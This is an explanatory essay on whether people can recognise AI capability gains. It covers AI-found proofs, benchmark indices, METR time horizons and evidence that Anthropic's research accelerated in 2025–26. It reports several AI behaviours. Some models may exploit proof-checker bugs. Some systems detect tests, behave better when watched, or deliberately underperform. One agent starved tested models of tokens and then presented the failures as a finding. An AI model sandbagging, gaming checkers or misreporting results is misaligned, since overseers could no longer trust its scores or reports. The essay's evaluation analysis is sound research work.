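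Proofs can have the same property. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking. It only has to confirm that each step obeys the rules, which it can do without an explanation of why the author chose that step over other valid ones.

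Many claims have no easy check. To confirm that a chess move is the best one available, a person might have to work through every possible reply, and every reply to those. Whether people can recognise a result therefore depends on the kind of claim as well as its author's intelligence.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. If this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that such a map is also reversible as a whole. A single map that met the condition but sent two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture.

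In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls his post on X very casual. The map acts on three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which for the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The rest of the check takes longer but is not conceptually harder.

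In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was harder, because 1,299 coefficients had to be zero for the determinant to be constant, and a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

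Other people confirmed the result on the day it was announced. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a check with the proof assistant Isabelle and notes that several other verifications appeared the same day. Almost as quickly, Tao explained the result by showing that the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split in three ways into a linear and a quadratic part, which is why three points end up in the same place. He still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

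*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, describes someone asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This was an access failure, because the map would have been easy to check but Claude did not have it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and came without a paper.

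The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives their reasons. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that the code ended in exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo, including one that covered 1,484,729 definitions and results, and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

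A computer cannot decide whether the statement it has checked is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The false version says "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but some statements are much harder to read. One AI-written proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state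 the paper's main theorem.

Another worry is that a clever system could fool the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people feared a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. In response, he built a checker that is formally proved never to accept a false proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof. A checker can be far less intelligent than the system it checks, as long as it makes no mistakes.

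People recognised the proof in a day, but understanding it has taken longer. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians were meanwhile still working through a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared months earlier. People accepted the unreadable proof first, even though they could in principle read Masullo's argument from beginning to end.

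A quick check lets people recognise a result only once it exists. Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that in October 2026 Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Williams reports that expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Checking the proof also did not settle what it implied about AI. Yudkowsky said it was the warning sign that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI, while Williams thought the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Zador compared Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search.

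### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and all the disputed answers turned out to be correct.

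Such mistakes matter more as a system improves. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, its errors are unrelated to the system's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. A system that answers half the questions correctly will disagree with the key about 525 times and be right in about 25 of those. One that answers 990 correctly will disagree about 60 times and be right in about 50. A grader who counts every disagreement as the system's error will therefore be wrong in about 5% of the disagreements with the weaker system and about 83% of those with the stronger one.

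Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this pattern in six widely used physics tests. Experts traced the causes of 308 errors. The test was at fault in 194 cases, usually because of a wrong solution or an unclear question. The grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model was wrong in only 19. For four of the tests, the experts reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected all of one model's attempts. Faulty questions are especially common among these, so the model's own mistakes probably caused a larger share of its failures overall.

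Some of the graders' errors had nothing to do with superior intelligence. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had it in the equivalent form √6*P*/18. The disputed answers in *TheoPhysEval* are closer to the case Hutter had in mind, because the system had done better than the specialists. But the specialists could see this once someone asked them to look again. If they had been unable to follow the correct solution, they might have kept defending their own.

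### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo estimated, based on human games, that a person would have played the move about once in ten thousand times.

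AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. The commentators had judged it by what strong players normally do, which is a good way to detect mistakes by weaker players. But judging a stronger player this way makes an improvement look like an error, because both depart from normal play.

A strange move by a strong program can be a mistake. In the fourth game, Lee made an unexpected move, and AlphaGo answered with several moves that looked like mistakes and were, and it lost the game. The commentators could not have distinguished these mistakes from brilliant moves by their strangeness alone.

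In Go, unlike in most of life, everyone can agree on who has won even if nobody can explain a particular move. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a player has about a 19 per cent chance of doing at least that well against an equal opponent. Over the following winter, a new version played 60 fast games online against top professionals and lost none, so people could see that it was better without understanding its moves.

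### Where only outcomes can tell

Most strategic decisions cannot be proved right, and nobody can replay them repeatedly to compare the results. Suppose that an AI system advises a company on whether to enter new markets, and that an ordinary adviser is right half the time. If the system is right 60 per cent of the time, the company needs roughly 150 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking an ordinary adviser for a better one. At one decision a month, that would take more than twelve years. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, eight decisions are enough.

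A large improvement in intelligence should therefore be easier to recognise from outcomes than a slight one, contrary to the noise argument. But if each decision takes five years to succeed or fail, even the eight decisions will be too slow to help during a takeoff that lasts four months. Outcomes also depend on things other than judgement, such as how much money the company has.

Research judgement is especially slow to test, because it can take decades to learn whether a problem was a good choice. Chandra and colleagues think that current agents lack the "taste" of physicists. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrate on details that people find uninteresting, and when they get stuck, they are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem. This is the researchers' impression, which they could not quantify. A Go commentator might have said the same about move 37,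 so the complaint alone does not show that the agents' taste is worse than ours. Some support for it comes from results reported by Ansari and colleagues, who set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded in mathematics. The agents did not fully solve any of the problems.

Persuasion is easier to measure. An experimenter can ask people for their opinions, let a random half of them talk to an AI system, and then ask everyone again. But the people it persuades are poor judges of how they were persuaded, because they will think they heard good arguments. The experimenter could have the system argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others. If it succeeded equally often with both groups, it would be persuasive, but its success would be no reason to believe it. The same problem arises when a person grades an AI system's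 strategy or research plan, since a high grade may reflect how well the system argued for it.

### Unreadable work and noise

Hutter expected advanced minds to compress their data until it looked random. The Riemann proof was hard to read for nearly the opposite reason, which is that it was much longer than necessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own guess, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day. When people cannot follow an AI system's work, the system may be more intelligent than they are, or the work may just be untidy.

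Nobody mistook the 17 million lines for noise, because Claude had written them in a language that people designed and they ended in a statement that people already understood. A system that developed its own mathematics could prove statements that people did not already understand. Proof checkers would still accept its proofs, but people might have to read thousands of lines of new definitions to learn what it had proved, and might not see why it mattered. If the system also used a private language, as Hutter's insiders might, outsiders could not check its proofs.

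So people can recognise an intelligence even when its reasoning is beyond them. They are likely to miss it when it works on questions they have not asked and its effects are hard to score or slow to appear. AI research only partly meets these conditions. Laboratory staff can test a training method that none of them understands by checking whether the new model scores higher, but they cannot learn from the score what else the method has changed.

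## Whether tests built on human tasks keep working

AI labs usually compare a new model with earlier ones on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that people have written and know how to mark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become too easy for the best models within years or even months. If AI is about to surpass the people who write the tests, scores could flatten just when progress is most important to follow.

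### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get:

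score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1. An old model that has taken only the easy test scores 50 per cent. A newer one scores 90 per cent on the easy test and 50 per cent on the hard one. The newest has taken only the hard test and scores 90 per cent. Each model is then 22 points more capable than the one before, so the newest is 44 points above the oldest, although they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues, whose paper introduced the method, linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way with only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

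Epoch's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to them. No human appears on the scale, so the index has no ceiling at the human level, but it does need benchmarks that are hard enough. The table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last two rows apply Epoch's formula to the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026.

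| Index score | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

ARC-AGI separates a model at 140 from one at 150 very well. But if it had 400 questions, the scores of the two leading models would differ by only about two questions, and a few badly written ones could hide the difference. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this loss of precision with a simplified version of the index, in which one result puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 per cent puts it at 176, give or take 4. People can restore the precision by writing harder benchmarks, as long as they can still mark the answers.

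The points are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose size depends on the statistical model behind the test. Going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice as much, without any model answering a new question.

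### Why one number fits so well

A single score is useful only if results on one benchmark help predict results on others. Benchmarks do rank models quite similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median is 0.73, and it is still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

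Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing older models with newer ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Similarly, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but height barely predicts vocabulary among children born in the same month. Benchmarks that cover only recent models might therefore disagree more.

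Psychologists test for general intelligence with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that explain the correlations between tests. When researchers first applied it to language models, they got conflicting results. *ADELE technical blog* reports that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić (2023) found only one. Ilić and Gignac again reported a general factor in 2024. The blog takes the conflict as a sign that the tests did not cover enough abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human ability, and AI may need a different set, much as children need different tests from adults.

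In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They warn that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise, so it is unclear when a higher rank means a more capable model.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related technique to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, the first component, captures about half. In humans, the first component typically captures a similar share, 40 to 60 per cent, of the variation in a set of mental tests. The second component for models is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised them as Anthropic's Claude models, so the post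 calls this component "Claudiness".

The post offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but benchmark scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on each in turn. The post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It cites developers' large spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

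Whether an index score would reflect a large gain in an untested ability depends on which explanation is right. In a deep world, a system that became far better at something nobody tests would probably get better at tested tasks too, and its score would rise. In a contingent world, it could become extraordinarily persuasive, for example, while its score stayed the same. Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual benchmark to see whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what the developers trained the models on, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

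### Putting people on the scale

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to add people to an index of AI capabilities, in nine groups ranging from average humans to committees of experts. A single scale could not fit both people and models, because it has to treat the same tests as harder for everyone. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite.

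The post therefore uses four scales. By the end of August 2026, the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge. On long practical tasks they had just reached the level of a skilled generalist, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not experts.

On one chemistry test, people with a doctorate in the field scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. The test rewards remembering facts from the whole of chemistry, which no chemist needs to do, so a model can score far above them without being better at chemical research.

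The human levels are uncertain because only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist. Six of the researchers' ten runs of the analysis gave the results above. The other four fitted the data equally well but placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles but would soon pass every human group on practical tasks. This is a practical version of the philosophical objection to ranking all minds on one scale, because the researchers used four scales and still could not say exactly where people belonged on them.

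### Record scores and unfinished jobs

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 beat the previous record of 169 and was above the earlier trend, but cautioned that it was only one data point. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, says the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But by Anthropic's figures, it completed only 41.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents do real freelance jobs at least as well as a professional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called the model "jagged AGI".

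Both measures can be right despite the gap. A client cannot use an animation with the last scene missing, so a project counts as a failure even if the agent did most of it well. This makes progress look slow, then sudden. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of the 240 projects. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.2 scores 174. If Epoch's formula also describes the freelance projects, a curve through the two models' results implies that going from 150 to 160 raises the completion rate by about 6 percentage points, going from 164 to 174 raises it by about 28, and going from 190 to 200 would raise it by only 8.

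The curve also predicts about 25 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, at 169, compared with Anthropic's figure of about 21 per cent. Three models are not enough to confirm the formula, but they show how the completion rate could double between two leading models without a dramatic jump in general capability. Someone who followed only the Remote Labor Index might think an explosion was under way in 2026 and had ended a few years later. The index would also stop being informative near 100 per cent, because it counts work that barely matches a professional's the same as work that is far better.

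To test whether AI could do their own jobs, Hong and colleagues gave leading models regular work from Epoch, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they use for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next generation did not meet the employee standard either.

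Hong and colleagues have already removed chart-making from the test and partly automated it, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. They disclosed this, and the removal makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated. But if they kept removing tasks once AI could do them, the test would hide progress in the same way as the AI effect.

Performance is also uneven within technical work. Epoch calculates separate indices for different fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Lee's overall score for Astra was 166, three points lower than the one Epoch reported in November. That revision is more than half the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2, so small differences at the top of the index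 deserve little weight.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is an attempt to measure AI in a unit people understand. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. If the curve crosses 50 per cent at tasks that take people two hours, the system has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours, even though it may need only a few minutes to do them itself.

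An advantage of this measure is that it can keep doubling instead of approaching 100 per cent. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 2026 update, estimates that they have doubled every three and a half months for models released since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. Some of the recent growth may be noise. A reader pointed out that the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time had grown more slowly, although it used to rise together with the main measure.

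Time horizons also correlate fairly well with Epoch's index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among the models they checked, compared with 62 per cent for the typical single benchmark.

But METR needs tasks long enough to make the AI fail. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that even an expanded set was nearly saturated by February. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later that year, it could only put the time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every three and a half months, that interval spans more than nine months of progress, so the result could not show whether the model was on trend or far ahead of it.

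Longer tasks would help, but METR can't measure their length until people have done them. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used their index to project a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028. To check this properly, METR would have to pay skilled people, preferably several per task, to spend four months on a single task. A four-month takeoff could be over before any of them finished. METR could estimate the lengths instead, but then an error in the estimates would look like a change in the AI.

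A time horizon can describe only work that people are able to finish, so it will eventually stop working as a measure of AI. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, so nobody could say how long the proof would take a person working without AI.

### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested whether a capability index could detect an acceleration in AI progress. They simulated a history of AI in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, generated benchmark scores from it, and gave their program only the scores. With moderate noise, the program usually detected the change within two or three months. Increasing the noise delayed detection much more than making the acceleration smaller did.

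The program also raised an alarm in 38 per cent of the histories with no acceleration. Suppose an agency checks 100 periods and progress accelerates in ten of them. Even if the program detects all ten, it will raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

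When they applied the program to real models, it found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, just short of their alarm threshold of 2. METR's time horizons, which come from largely different tasks, showed a similar change in the same year. The agreement makes a real acceleration more likely, and shows how a strict threshold can miss one. Companies with internal indices, such as Anthropic, can look for such changes before they release a model, but they face the same statistical problems.

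### How developers misjudged their own speed

One could also ask people who use AI whether it speeds them up. In 2025, METR tested this in a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models that were then among the best available.

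Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for predictions had expected savings of nearly 40 per cent.

METR's later data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. But the trial no longer measures the effect reliably, because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for five of them. If the developer submits only the other five, the trial will show no effect, although AI saves a quarter of the time across all ten.

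Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. A developer who used to finish one task in an hour and a half might now finish three in two hours. Each task takes longer from start to finish, but the developer gets more than twice as much done per hour. METR has been looking for other methods, including automated analysis of records of the agents' work.

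Participants in the original trial perceived a speed-up that was not there. This is strong evidence that people can misjudge an acceleration even in their own work, but it does not show that they will overlook a real one. A company that relied on its engineers' impressions might announce an acceleration too early, or dismiss a real one because the engineers had been wrong before. The trial also supports Cunningham and colleagues' doubts about the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

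### Systems that recognise a test

All these measures assume that an AI system performs as well as it can. METR reports that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. It warns that capable models may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, and it has improved its automated monitors for catching this. It is considering simulations that a system could not distinguish from real use, but it is not sure that anyone can build them.

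Reading a system's reasoning can help examiners notice when it has recognised a test, for example if it writes "this looks like a test". But models increasingly reason without writing down the steps. A transcript may then fail to show how well the system would have handled a harder question, or whether it had worked out the right answer before giving a wrong one. Both scores and transcripts can therefore understate what it can do. METR is also exploring probes that look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, which would not depend on what it writes.

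A capability index might reveal a system that deliberately underperformed on only some subjects. Ho and colleagues noticed that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. They attributed this to what Anthropic had trained the models for, but an unexplained weakness in a subject such as cybersecurity would stand out in the same way. A system that underperformed equally on everything would look like a weaker model. To detect this, examiners would have to compare its scores with what it did outside the tests, when it had no reason to think anyone was grading it.

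## Whether the acceleration of 2025 and 2026 was recognised as it happened

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Over the following year, people could have made the opposite mistake and missed a real speed-up. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that a year later AI itself was the main reason. A doubling is far short of an intelligence explosion, but any explosion would pass through that stage. Anthropic had promised to watch for a doubling, outside evaluators checked the company's reasoning, and bloggers argued over the public figures, so we can see who noticed the change, when, and what delayed the others.

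### A survey of sixteen people

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to show this, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The 16 respondents would all have chosen that answer whether they put the chance at 40 per cent or at zero.

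The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as a main input to its decision on the risk threshold, and one label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but questioning only the worrying answers tends to reduce their number. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

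METR also disagreed with the argument itself, because Anthropic had looked for full automation when it should also have looked for acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not replaced its researchers, but progress might still be many times faster.

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. But evidence from public use comes only after a release. When METR finished its review in late April, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

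### A jump that could have been a fluke

Claude models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered less dramatic explanations. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period. The company might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. In that case, it had brought forward some future progress and could not keep up the pace.

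The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score was poor evidence of how fast the best models were improving, although it seemed to support the view that nothing lasting had changed.

Reports from staff did not settle the matter either. Anthropic's engineers had estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post calls this very unlikely.

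Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, although the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note on what the figure implied for research, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if code and all other work matter equally, eight times as much code with no increase in other work multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The calculation fails if AI writes longer or worse code than people do.

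### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had decided in advance what kind of acceleration would count as a warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links precautions to thresholds, including one for AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly automation rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

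The company regards this doubling as a possible early warning of disaster. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it says its main concern is a scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year.

The risk report that Anthropic published in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured all the improvement in its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the actual speed-up was plausibly above 2 already.

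Two of Anthropic's measures gave quite different impressions of Model 2, its most advanced model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. On the capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, a lead that Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. The other measure tested whether models could find the causes of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model scoring 85 per cent might be able to replace its research staff.

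Someone who followed only the index would have seen an ordinary month. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underestimated Model 2 because Anthropic had not trained it to be good at everything. If so, an index of general ability was a poor way to judge a model built to help with research.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

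Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times the old rate amounts to eleven days of progress at the old rate. No capability index is nearly that precise. A threshold has to be somewhere, but a company this close to it cannot know which side it is on, and saying "not yet" implies that it can.

Anthropic had planned to complete certain precautions by the time it crossed the threshold, such as keeping logs of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore such a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions against a model that seems dangerous even if it has not crossed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company had just updated this threshold. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling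 shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

On the same day as its review, METR published a broader study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

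According to a METR list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. They did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public part of the evidence came from Anthropic's capability index, and the result depended on how METR analysed the index.

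| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and one of them found almost no acceleration.

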